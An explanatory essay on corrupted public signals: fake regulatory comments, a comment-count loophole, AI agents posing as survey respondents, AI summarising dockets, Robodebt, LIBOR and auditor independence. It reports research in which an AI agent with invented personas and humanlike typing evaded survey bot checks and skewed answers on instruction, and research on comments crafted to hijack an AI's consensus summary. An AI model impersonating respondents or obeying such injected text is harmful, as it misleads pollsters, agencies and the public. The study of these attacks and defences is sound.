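A rule can reach a whole country without a computer, as when a committee of about seven people set grain procurement for all of China. But the committee's orders passed through provinces, prefectures and counties, and people at each level could delay or bend them. During the government's response to the famine, officials sometimes ignored black-market trading and let starving peasants eat unripe crops from the fields, both of which were illegal. Meng and colleagues say this helped keep people alive until the next harvest. Software enforcing the same rules would have allowed these exceptions only if somebody had written them in beforehand.

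Peng's warning shows that being able to object is not enough if the people in charge refuse to listen. Automation would not make them listen, and it would not remove an official's reason to influence a figure his career depends on. In Xi'an the readings went to the central government automatically, so officials interfered with the air before the sampler could measure it.

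## How reliable are public comments and surveys now that AI can write and read them?

Public comments and many online surveys are open to anyone, and the agency or pollster often can't tell who responded. Chinese officials, by contrast, needed access to the reports or the monitors to falsify harvest or pollution figures.

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) usually requires an American federal agency to publish the text of a proposed regulation, invite comments and consider them before making the rule final. The agency keeps the comments in a docket, the public file on that proposal. According to GAO, the APA doesn't require commenters to say who they are or agencies to verify their identities.

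### Who wrote the net neutrality comments?

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. The proposal drew more than 22 million comments, up from nearly 4 million for the original rules, which was a record at the time.

The New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments submitted to the Federal Communications Commission in its 2017 net neutrality proceeding were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. Fake comments outnumbered genuine ones by about four to one, so they could have reversed the total even if every genuine commenter had taken the same side.

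About 8.5 million of the fakes came from a campaign that the broadband industry funded through a group called Broadband for America. The group hired lead generators, firms that collect people's details for marketing, to recruit supporters with gift cards and prize draws. Nearly all of these firms "simply fabricated consumers' responses", according to the investigators' report (quoted in Common Dreams, 2021). The campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 50 cents for each fake comment.

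Three of the firms agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties and repayment of profits. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, but concluded that the companies had ignored warning signs, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*.

Brookings notes that one college student produced another 7.7 million comments with a computer program. Fabrication on this scale did not need a modern language model. The lead generators often attached the names of living or dead people to computer-generated text. Language models make it easy to word each comment differently, which matters because agencies already have software that groups letters with large blocks of identical text.

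### The Southern California air board

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in and around Los Angeles, rejected a plan to phase out gas furnaces and water heaters. The plan would have charged fees on new gas appliances, starting at $100 for a furnace and $50 for a water heater. District staff estimated that it would have prevented nearly 2,500 early deaths.

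Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails against the plan through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. An ordinary item on the board's agenda attracts only a handful of comments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments*.

The district's cybersecurity team contacted a few of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, suggested that the three might have forgotten.

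Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the emails were false. Even if they came from a random sample, three denials out of five would be consistent with anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent of the emails being false. People surprised to hear about an email sent in their name may also be more likely to reply than people who remember sending one. The district said it could not draw a definite conclusion. If a hundred people in a random sample had replied and sixty had denied writing, the range would have been roughly 50 to 70 percent, enough to show a serious problem.

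Clevinger also says AI did not write the letters in this campaign, though clients use the tool to write letters in others. He won't say how the company produced the messages, citing confidentiality agreements. He says the campaign contacted more than half a million people, so 20,000 genuine messages would mean about 4 percent of them responded, which doesn't seem impossible.

Whether the named sender consented to a letter matters more than whether AI wrote it. A resident who asks an AI tool to draft her letter may still hold the opinion in it, but a letter sent in her name without her approval is false even if a person wrote it.

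People inside the agency said the emails almost certainly influenced the board, but the board might have voted the same way without them. Almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups also opposed the plan, according to the consultant who ran the campaign. One board member who voted against the plan said it would raise the cost of household appliances.

### A counter that accepted any number

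Until September 2026, one person could make a federal docket look busy without writing thousands of comments. On regulations.gov, where most federal agencies collect comments, a person who attached a file could say that it contained comments from more than one person. They could then enter any number from 1 to 999,999 as the number of people the submission represented, and the site added that number to the docket's public count.

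Marcum and Haddad exposed this flaw in July 2026 and described what happened next in a later post, *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (2026). They had tested the form on a Bureau of Land Management docket, and by the next day its comment count had gone from 310 to over a million, an increase that a single entry of 999,999 would have been enough to produce.

The flaw had probably already misled the press. In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed new rules for federal grants that would give political appointees more power over research funding. By the deadline the site showed 496,769 comments, according to AIP, and reporters wrote that there were half a million. OMB has since posted 164,654, about a third of that. Some of the difference may be real signatures on petitions, since the form's question was meant for group submissions, but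 it is impossible to tell from the count.

Marcum and Haddad then looked for other suspicious dockets. They took a random sample of 300 proposed rules whose comment periods had closed since January 2025 and compared the number of comments received with the number posted. The two numbers were close for most rules, but the docket for a maintenance order on one Airbus model listed 656,575 comments received and 4 posted. They could not prove that somebody had inflated the first number, but they could think of no other explanation.

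A large gap between the number of comments received and the number posted can also be innocent. The Environmental Protection Agency often posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones. For one water rule, it received 121,798 comments and posted only 2,095. Treating every such gap as fraud would therefore wrongly implicate many ordinary letter campaigns.

The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question from the form on September 4, 2026, and gave the count a clearer description six days later. It did not correct the old counts. The Bureau of Land Management docket still shows more than a million submissions, so research or models based on past counts would still include the false ones.

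### How many comments is a lot?

A count of genuine comments is also hard to interpret, because the number varies enormously between proposals. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) analysed 62,432 dockets with 19.8 million published comments. The average is about 317 comments per docket, but few dockets are close to that number. For example, if nine dockets have 20 comments each and a tenth has 3,000, the average is 318, far from the count for any of them.

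A small number of dockets account for a large share of all comments. Marcum and Paine found that the distribution of comments across dockets roughly follows a power law, though a strict power law does not fit recent years and a log-normal curve fits about as well. The distribution's tail is also growing heavier. Agencies published about 46,000 comments a year from 2000 to 2007 and about 1.5 million a year from 2016 to 2025, but the number of dockets did not rise to match.

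The FCC runs its own comment system, so these figures exclude comments on the net neutrality repeal. That docket alone received more comments than Marcum and Paine counted across all 62,432 dockets.

Heavy tails make it harder to spot a false count by its size alone, because enormous real counts sometimes occur. If the errors have a heavier tail than real public interest does, as in the corrupt building database, the highest counts are also the least safe to act on. In a ranking by comments received, the Airbus order would come well above the OMB grant rule, which really did attract at least 164,000 comments.

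### An AI agent that answers surveys

An agency can pay for a survey of public opinion instead of counting comments. Many cheap online surveys recruit people who sign up to answer questions for money. Pollsters screen them with attention checks, questions with a known correct answer that catch careless people and simple bots.

The political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent to test these defences, using a commercial language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and a prompt of about 500 words (Westwood, 2025, *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*). For each survey, the agent received an invented identity, with an age, income, education and home state. It kept a record of its answers so that later ones would be consistent with earlier ones. It also imitated human reading times and mouse movements, and typed its answers one key at a time, with mistakes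 and corrections.

Westwood gave the agent each of 20 attention checks 300 times, and it failed 10 of the 6,000 trials. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, the agent typed 17 every time.

Some researchers try to catch AI with tasks that are easy for a model but hard for most people, such as quoting the Constitution exactly. The agent declined 97.7 percent of these. Its answers were also consistent with each other. For example, when its invented identity was over 65, it reported about three children on average but no hours at children's sports events, since the children would have grown up. However, it named three quarters of the state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically good for a typical person.

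He then told the agent to favour one political party while still reporting its own party membership truthfully. Without this instruction, 38.3 percent of its answers backed the Republican candidate for president in 2028. The share rose to 97.3 percent when he told it to favour Republicans and fell to 1 percent when he told it to favour Democrats.

Westwood estimated how many false respondents it would take to change the results of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents each. Between 10 and 52 would have changed which candidate was ahead, and between 55 and 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error.

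These numbers are small mainly because the race was close. In a poll of 1,600 people, a lead of one percentage point means 16 more supporters, so 17 false answers for the trailing candidate would put that candidate ahead. The same 17 answers would hardly matter to an agency that wanted to know whether support for a policy was nearer 30 or 60 percent.

### How many survey respondents are AI agents?

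Westwood showed that an agent could complete a survey, but he didn't test whether it could go undetected in a commercial panel. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that this is much harder. The better panels keep a lasting identity for each member, check devices, and look for odd patterns across many surveys. They also criticise Westwood for withholding his code, which prevents others from repeating the test. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific, which runs such a panel, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply.

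Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, so they knew that these respondents were human. Several tests were useless because many real people failed them. The researchers kept the five that worked best, including checks on typing rhythm and instructions in invisible text that only a machine would read. Only 2.4 percent of the people failed at least one of the five, while every commercial AI agent given simple instructions did.

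The researchers then ran the survey on seven online platforms, with 76 to 205 respondents on each. The share who failed at least one test ranged from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. Prolific's failure rate did not differ significantly from that of people tested in person.

If every AI agent fails the tests and 2.4 percent of people do too, these results imply that agents made up about 4 percent of the respondents at Prolific and about 40 percent at MTurk. Both estimates are rough and may be too high, because people who paste in text or look up answers can also fail.

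A study that Prolific paid for found fewer. It flagged under 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and around 16 percent of 400 responses from MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and has not let outsiders test its detector. The study's lead researcher thinks the flagged answers came mostly from old-fashioned scripted bots, because those answers were much worse than the ones AI chatbots gave to the same survey.

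AI agents can shift a poll even if nobody has told them to favour a party. In Westwood's test, the agent with no partisan instruction preferred the Democratic candidate by 18 points. If the public were evenly split and 4 percent of a poll's respondents were agents like this one, the poll would show a false Democratic lead of about 0.7 points. At 40 percent, the false lead would be about 7 points. A different model could lean another way, so a pollster can't simply subtract the error.

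### Profit and sabotage

Most people who cheat on surveys want money, which limits what they will spend on cheating. Zhang and colleagues asked an expert who knew all their tests to build an agent that could pass them. The agent avoided detection on every test it attempted, but it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with about 8 for a person, and each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody could earn a living this way.

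For somebody who wants to change the result, however, the 52 AI respondents needed to reverse the poll with the widest margin of Westwood's seven would cost $324, at $6.23 each. That excludes the work of building the agent and getting 52 accounts into the panel, which Rothschild and colleagues consider the hardest part. But the running costs alone would hardly stop a political campaign or a foreign government.

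How a survey recruits people makes a bigger difference. Pew Research Center calculates that someone with five AI accounts, each taking 200 surveys a day for $1 apiece, could in theory make $30,000 a month. On Pew's own panel, which it recruits by random selection, that person would have one account and take fewer than two surveys a month for about $11 each, making at most $22. Pew has an interest in defending its panel, but its argument also applies to sabotage, because an attacker can't choose to be selected.

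The household surveys behind the American and British unemployment rates also choose whom to ask. AI respondents therefore threaten them much less than falling response rates do, although a person selected for the survey could still ask a chatbot to fill in an online form. Face-to-face interviews avoid this problem almost entirely, according to *Public opinion trends in American society*. The risk from AI respondents is highest when a city or an agency buys a quick opt-in poll and treats it as a measure of public opinion.

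People can also invent polls without surveying anyone. In August 2026 an organisation admitted that it had made up polls as a "social experiment". A political candidate, at least one news outlet and some websites that combine polls had already shared the results, according to AAPOR (2026), the professional body for survey researchers. An automated rule that took its figures from one of those websites would have needed a separate check that the poll had taken place.

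### When agencies use AI to read the comments

Agencies are also turning to AI to read large dockets. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each comment supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI to sort comments by topic and detect their sentiment, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). At least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments. The British government has a similar tool called Consult.

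Sentiment tools can identify the majority view correctly and still misstate the size of the minority. Suppose 95 percent of comments oppose a rule and 5 percent support it, and a tool counts one in twenty comments from each side as belonging to the other. It will report 90.5 percent opposed and 9.5 percent in support, which is nearly double the true level of support.

Two analyses of public comments on the OMB grant rule found overwhelming opposition, but their estimates differed by up to about seven percentage points. STAT and researchers at the University of North Carolina found that around 95 percent of the published comments were opposed. NASA Watch's *Let's Destroy American Science* (2026) reports that *The Washington Post* used AI to classify more than 50,000 comments, with reporters checking a sample, and found at least 88 percent opposed. Misreading could explain the difference, but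 the two teams may also have used different comments and definitions.

Matching an argument with the part of a rule it concerns, or with the agency's reply, is harder. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments from 44 agencies and built software to do this. One of its matching models had an overall F1 score of 0.69, on a scale from 0 to 1 where a high score means that the model finds most of the true matches and makes few false ones. The score was between 0.73 and 0.81 for four agencies, including the Federal Aviation Administration, but below 0.1 for six others, including the Food and Drug Administration.

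The very low scores are unreliable because the test data contained only 1 to 25 true matches for each of those six agencies. A larger language model also supplied the answers treated as correct, so the scores measure agreement with that model. Spangher and colleagues passed the likely matches from this step to the larger model for a final decision, and people who checked samples from each stage found 95 percent of the labels correct. But an agency that bought a tool because of its average score could get far worse results on its own dockets.

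About 29 percent of the comments could not be analysed because the files were unavailable or the software could not read them. The share was 57 percent at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Companies and experts often put their evidence in attached documents, so the missing comments may include some of the most useful ones. An official who sees only the summary wouldn't know they were missing.

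Spangher and colleagues also asked language models how a proposed rule should change, as an agency might to predict the public's response. Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' suggestions matched a point real commenters had raised. Most models' suggestions were closer to comments from government bodies than to those from labour unions, and giving the models a persona did not remove this skew. Models' predictions are therefore a poor substitute for consulting the public.

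A language model receives comments in the same form as its instructions, so a participant can deliberately write text that changes how the model summarises everyone else's views. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested this kind of attack on AI-written consensus statements, using opinions from a 2023 experiment in the United Kingdom. The attacks could amplify one view, suppress another or redirect the consensus, and how well they worked depended on how opinion was divided and on the style of persuasion. Gudiño-Rosero also examined defences, including software that looks for such text and additional training for the model.

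This resembles the flaw in the regulations.gov counter, because one submission can have the influence of many. But it is harder to notice, since a distorted summary may read well, while a million comments on an obscure docket look odd.

### Does it matter, if agencies don't count votes?

US agencies can avoid much of this problem because the Administrative Procedure Act requires them to consider the "relevant matter presented" in comments but, as Marcum and Paine point out, not how many people wrote. Eight million copies of a letter contain the same arguments as one copy, so an agency that answers the arguments and ignores the total should reach the same decision whether or not the copies are genuine.

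In the net neutrality case, the FCC cited individual comments in its decision, and the researcher Cassandra Handan-Nader later recovered about 1,200 links between comments and the FCC's responses. Arguments also seem to matter in ordinary dockets. Spangher and colleagues found that agencies agreed with 25 percent of the comments they responded to, partly agreed with 11 percent and disagreed with 35 percent. They linked about 18 percent of all comments to a response. Agencies didn't necessarily ignore the rest, since many comments contain no argument that needs an answer.

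The protection works best when an agency can check a claim without knowing who made it. Suppose a city proposes a new boiler standard and receives a comment that the required part costs $400, not the $150 officials assumed. The city can ask suppliers, and the answer will be the same whether a plumber, a lobbyist or a language model wrote the comment. But if the comment describes a tenant who would have to go without heating, and is written in her name, the city needs to check that she exists.

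It works less well when officials care about the total. The APA does not apply to the Southern California board, which is not a federal agency, and the board's elected members have an obvious reason to notice 20,000 emails. Even federal agencies have occasionally cited the percentage of comments favouring an approach as a reason to adopt it, and members of Congress pay attention to these figures, as Brookings notes. The New York investigators said that many of the fake net neutrality comments gave "cover" for the repeal, so a false count can help officials defend a decision they had already made, even if it doesn't change that decision.

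An agency that has a duty to answer arguments can also be overwhelmed by AI-written comments. In one study described by Brookings, a program submitted 1,001 AI-written comments to an agency, and the officials who screened them could not identify them as computer-generated. Somebody could now produce a million distinct comments, each with plausible points and citations. At five minutes each, one person would need about 42 years of full-time work to read them. The agency arguably has to consider them all, because the law does not require comments to be written by a human.

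In practice an agency would use AI to read public comments, and its decision would then depend on how accurate the tool was and how well it resisted manipulation. The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to give reasons for their decisions, and former federal officials quoted by Bloomberg warn that courts may overturn rules made with AI tools. An official who can't explain why the software left out an important objection will have trouble showing that the agency considered it.

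Public comments are a bad guide for an agency that needs to know what the public thinks, even if none are fake, because people with strong views are the most likely to write. Brookings suggests that the agency could instead convene a representative group of citizens, brief them and ask for their views. Because the agency would choose the participants, it would be much harder for a campaign to flood the process.

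On October 26, 2026, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, asked the public for evidence on how agencies receive, publish and respond to comments. Submissions are due by December 28. According to the National Law Review, the request mentions "algorithmic tools" but does not name AI. The Conference can't compel agencies to follow its recommendations, though the National Law Review expects them to follow them promptly. It would help if the Conference asked each agency for the error rate of its tools on its own dockets and the number of comments the tools could not read.

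## What lets a bad signal harm a whole system, and which checks contain it?

An error in public data often does little damage because a clerk sees that a form makes no sense, a second office uses different figures, or the person affected complains and gets a correction. A bad signal does far more harm when nobody properly examines individual decisions, many decisions depend on one figure, averages hide whom the errors hurt, or people lose trust in the institution and react. Failures in welfare and finance illustrate the first two conditions. The evidence for the last two comes from two mathematical models that nobody has tested in the field.

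### Robodebt and the loss of human review

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, pays unemployment and student benefits each fortnight, based on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office's records show what each employer paid a person over a longer period, often a full year. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government compared the two in a debt-recovery scheme known as Robodebt, which used ordinary arithmetic rather than AI.

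Australia's Robodebt scheme spread a person's income evenly across the fortnights and treated each share as what the person had earned in that fortnight. If this was more than the person had reported at the time, they had to explain the difference. The scheme treated anyone who didn't as owing a debt, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

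Suppose a student earns $1,900 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims benefits. The tax record correctly shows $24,700 for the year. Averaging that over 26 fortnights gives $950 each, including the thirteen in which the student earned nothing, so the student seems to have hidden $950 in each of those thirteen.

Something similar happened to Deanna Amato. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* reports that she worked full-time for the first half of the 2011–12 tax year and then cut back to study. The café where she worked paid her $24,811 over the year, an average of about $949 a fortnight. The department replaced the income she had reported with that average. The amounts below come from Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), which her lawyers filed in court.

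| Date | What the government did | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2012 | Paid Amato student benefits | $2,882.20 |
| March 2018 | Demanded repayment, with a penalty of about 10 percent | $3,215.38 |
| September 2018 | Took her tax refund | $1,709.87 |
| March 2019 | Reduced the demand after a check | $2,754.82 |

Without the penalty, the reduced debt was $2,504.42. By that calculation, she had been entitled to only about $378 of the $2,882 she received. After she sued, the department obtained records from her employer and bank, and dropped the debt. The overpayment was $1.48, according to The New Daily's *Centrelink clears robo-debt in legal case* (2019).

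The Commonwealth of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) records that a compliance officer took part in the decision. The department had sent its letters to an address that Amato had left in 2014, so she did not reply. The officer left two phone messages about a day apart, then applied the averaged income less than an hour after the second. Under their instructions, officers could not rely on the income a person had originally reported unless they could verify it by talking to that person.

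An official made the decision but could not use the best evidence on file. The check in March 2019 had the same weakness. It corrected the start date of Amato's payments, an error that had made the first debt larger than the total she had received, but it did not change the averaging.

### Who has to prove the debt?

The even-earnings assumption was wrong for nearly everyone it affected. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the department's data for the public inquiry into Robodebt, writes in The Conversation that among people who had earnings, fewer than 3 percent of those on youth payments and around 5 percent of those on unemployment and student payments had a stable income over the year.

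A poor assumption does less damage if the agency has to confirm it before acting. Robodebt instead required the person to disprove it. In an invented example, a scheme flags 1,000 people, 200 of whom were overpaid. If 40 percent of the other 800 never reply, perhaps because they have moved or lost their payslips, the scheme creates 320 false debts. If the agency had to obtain payslips before claiming a debt, failing to reply would no longer create one.

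Extending the scheme to more people probably made this problem worse. Before Robodebt, staff had reviewed about 20,000 mismatched files a year. According to extracts from the inquiry's report, reposted by the interest group Self-Employed Australia, those reviews had probably already found most of the overpayments for those years. The remaining mismatches were therefore less likely to be real debts and needed more checking than the earlier ones.

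The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,100 each, and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court declared such debts invalid where the government had relied on averaged tax data alone. The earlier settlement was worth about $112 million, and the 2026 judgment approved a further $475 million in compensation after the inquiry uncovered new evidence.

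The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Evidence to the Commission also showed that welfare fraud was minuscule, according to a government summary published by DFAT, the foreign affairs department.

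The government had plenty of warning. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes, and a tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging as proof of a debt. But each decision cancelled one person's debt and left the rule in force for everyone else. An appeals system can work well for the people who use it but fail to stop a faulty rule, unless someone tracks the reasons appeals succeed and has the power to suspend the rule.

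Requiring real evidence also has drawbacks. Staff have to write to employers and banks, which takes time and money. An employer may learn that a worker has claimed benefits, and bank records reveal far more about a person than one fortnight's wages. Asking the claimant first protects privacy better, as long as a missing reply does not count as proof.

### Many decisions, one number

Robodebt's errors did not cancel out, because the same faulty calculation applied to everyone. Suppose 1,000 offices each estimate the cost of living with an independent error of about 10 percent. Their average will typically be off by about 0.3 percent. If they instead all use one national figure that is 10 percent too low, every office underpays. A shared figure can also attract manipulation, since one false report changes many payments.

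The best-known case comes from finance and involved no AI. The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was an estimate of the interest rate at which large banks could borrow from one another. Each day a panel of banks reported their rates, and an administrator averaged them after discarding the highest and lowest. *Robust Benchmark Design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2014) cites an estimate that $200 trillion of contracts depended on LIBOR, including business loans and mortgages. If all of these used the same rate, an error of 0.01 percentage points that lasted a year would move $20 billion from one side of the contracts to the other.

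Some banks understated their borrowing costs, especially during the 2007 to 2009 financial crisis, because a low rate made them look creditworthy. Others misreported to profit from their own contracts, and investigators found emails in which traders asked the colleagues who submitted the bank's LIBOR rate to raise or lower it. By February 2017, one American regulator had fined dealers $5.29 billion for manipulating LIBOR and similar benchmarks.

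Discarding extreme reports limits how far one bank can move the average, but a bank can still gain from a false report. Suppose eight banks report rates from 2.00 to 2.14 percent in steps of 0.02, and the administrator excludes the two highest and the two lowest, leaving an average of 2.07. Now the bank that should have reported 2.10 reports 1.00. The administrator excludes the false report, but the average now includes the 2.02 report that was previously excluded, and it falls to 2.05. A plain average would have fallen to 1.93. Even the smaller change would save a bank that had borrowed $10 billion at this rate $500,000 in three months.

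### How should a benchmark weigh its data?

Duffie and Dworczak study a benchmark built from actual trades instead of banks' reports. A trader can still distort it by buying above the fair price or selling below it. The trader loses money on that trade, but profits overall if their other contracts gain more than the trade loses. Manipulation is therefore most tempting when the market behind the benchmark is small compared with the contracts that depend on it. LIBOR was highly vulnerable to manipulation because banks made few of the loans it was supposed to measure.

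In their model, the administrator weights each trade by its size. The smallest trades should get almost no weight because they are the cheapest to distort. This resembles the advice to give less weight to data that people can easily manipulate. The weight should rise with size, but only up to a point, since the biggest trades may come from the people with the most to gain from distortion.

That upper limit fails if traders can split their orders. Suppose any trade above 10 units counts as 10. A distorted trade of 100 units then counts as 10, but the same trade split into ten trades of 10 units counts as 100. Duffie and Dworczak show that if the administrator can't detect or deter splitting, the best unbiased weighted average counts each trade in proportion to its size.

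They also find that the most accurate benchmark usually allows some manipulation, because removing every incentive to cheat can require weights that discard too much honest information. The best weight in the gaming model also left some gaming in place. Their results are theoretical and assume that traders do not collude, although traders at different banks sometimes worked together to move LIBOR.

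Banks stopped reporting rates for dollar LIBOR in June 2023, and most new dollar contracts use a rate based on actual overnight loans. For a public agency, the risk of manipulation depends on how much the suppliers of its data can gain by falsifying it. A LIBOR bank could make a large profit from a single false rate, but a shop gains almost nothing by changing its prices to influence the index used to adjust US Social Security benefits. An honest error in that index still affects everyone who receives the benefits.

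### Can a good average hide the damage?

A low average error rate can hide a high error rate in a small group. A tool that is wrong about 2 percent of people overall could be wrong about 21 percent of a group that makes up a twentieth of the population and 1 percent of everyone else. The comment-matching software had roughly this problem, scoring far worse on some agencies' dockets than it did on average.

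*Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (Itkin, 2026) examines whether an average can hide harm to people who connect different communities. Its simulation has 240 users in six communities. About 28 of the users are "bridges", who link communities that otherwise have little contact. Each user's content is harmless, productive or dangerous, but a regulator sees only a classifier's label. The regulator punishes some users based on these labels, and users learn from their rewards and punishments.

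Itkin varied the classifier's errors and ran each version 50 times. In the table, "usefulness" is the users' average payoff, and "governance loss" combines missed danger among bridges, false alarms about bridges and the cost of enforcement.

| Classifier | Usefulness | Bridges falsely flagged | Governance loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 2.213 | 0% | 0.039 |
| Moderate errors | 2.212 | 8% | 0.056 |
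| Many false alarms | 2.216 | 23% | 0.088 |
| Many missed dangers | 2.211 | 5% | 0.057 |

When false alarms were common, the governance loss more than doubled, but a regulator who watched only usefulness would have noticed nothing. Raising the cost of punishment to 15 times its original level did not make the errors any easier to detect from usefulness.

This result is weaker than it first appears, because governance loss counts false alarms about bridges by definition, so its rise is not independent evidence that anyone was harmed. The classifier also did not make more mistakes about bridges than about other users. In the version with many false alarms, it mislabels 20 percent of harmless content and 35 percent of productive content as dangerous, whoever posts it. Given the mix of content in the simulation, those rates alone imply false alarms about 23 percent of all users, the same as the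 share among bridges.

Itkin also reports that ordinary error rates for the whole population showed the differences very clearly, so a regulator who checked a sample of the labels would have found the problem without knowing who the bridges were. The simulation supports the narrower claim that a steady average outcome does not show that the decisions behind it are accurate.

Whether errors about bridges do more damage depends on how harm spreads. In one test, dangerous content on bridges spread no further than dangerous content elsewhere. Position mattered only when Itkin let danger pass along chains of users, and even then only under some conditions.

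In the simulation, the share of runs that went out of control rose with delay and barely changed with classifier errors. It was 6 percent when the regulator reacted to information up to 4 steps old, 16 percent at 6 steps and 30 percent at 8. The city's complaint loop behaved in the same way. Itkin's regulator would therefore need faster information to prevent runaway behaviour and a better classifier to treat users correctly.

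An adaptive regulator that could choose how heavily to target bridges did no better. It settled at about the same level whatever the errors were, although Itkin expected it to ease off when false alarms were common. This happened because its reward counted false alarms, which its choice did not affect, and left out the harm from punishing people over them. A controller that adjusts itself can repeat the original problem if its measure of success is a poor proxy.

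### Does lost trust feed on itself?

After a scandal like Robodebt, people may trust an agency less and react more angrily to its next mistake. Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, model trust and controversy together. If everyone in the model is alike, it reduces to three lines:

next trust = a × trust + (1 − a) × original trust − b × controversy

next memory = γ × memory + α × trust + β × controversy

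controversy = baseline + memory

Here a is the share of any change in trust that persists into the next round, b is how much controversy damages trust, and α is the effect of trust on controversy. The public remembers a fraction γ of past controversy, and β is how strongly controversy generates more controversy.

A disturbance dies out if the largest eigenvalue of this system is below 1 in size, so that repeated rounds shrink any disturbance instead of enlarging it. When trust and controversy affect each other only weakly, as in most of the simulations, the condition is close to

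γ + β < 1.

With γ at 0.5, the simulated system became unstable when β passed about 0.50. With β at 0.3, the limit for γ was about 0.70. In both cases, β + γ was about 1 at the limit. Recovery slows near this limit, so a disturbance takes about 7 rounds to halve when β + γ is 0.9, but about 69 when it is 0.99. The shape of the social network hardly changed the limit in the cases Lai and colleagues tested, though they warn that it can matter elsewhere.

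The condition for stability does not depend on the level of trust, so even a highly trusted institution can be close to instability. A stable system may also be a bad one, because controversy can fade when people give up complaining.

But in Lai and colleagues' simulations, the instability comes from controversy that generates more controversy, not from the loss of trust. They reason that a visible, trusted system attracts attention, so they assume that more trust leads to more controversy (a positive α). When a scandal reduces trust, later controversy is therefore slightly weaker, so the loss of trust does not quite reinforce itself.

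The opposite assumption seems at least as plausible for a welfare agency. Suppose each lost point of trust adds c points of controversy. If a and γ + β are each below 1, the system then recovers only if

b × c < (1 − a) × (1 − γ − β).

If trust recovers a fifth of its loss each round and controversy alone would fade by a fifth, the right side is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The system is then on the edge of instability when each point of controversy lowers trust by 0.2 points and each lost point of trust adds 0.2 points of controversy. This variant is only an illustration, but it shows that a feedback loop can grow even when controversy would fade by itself.

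Lai and colleagues have not fitted their parameters to data, so no government can use the threshold to judge its position. The model also leaves out how lost trust changes the signal, for instance when tenants stop calling the city because they think inspectors never help.

### Auditors who do not depend on the people they audit

The best evidence on checks comes from field experiments where officials or companies had good reason to lie. Neither of the two experiments described below involved AI.

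In the Indian state of Gujarat, large polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the client. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 factories.

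They randomly chose about half of the factories for the new arrangement. There, auditors no longer depended on their clients:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements found that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect from people who knew what it was. The new arrangement made auditors about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Auditors who worked under both arrangements were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come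 simply from using more honest people.

Factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters improved. This reduction was modest compared with the change in reporting. Accurate readings help only if the regulator acts on them, and Gujarat's regulator concentrated its penalties on extreme violations.

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because most of them began together. China's experience with air monitoring suggests that central payment alone may not be enough, since cities there could still offer business to the firms that ran their stations. The reform also costs money, because someone has to pay fees high enough for proper measurements and send engineers to repeat some of them.

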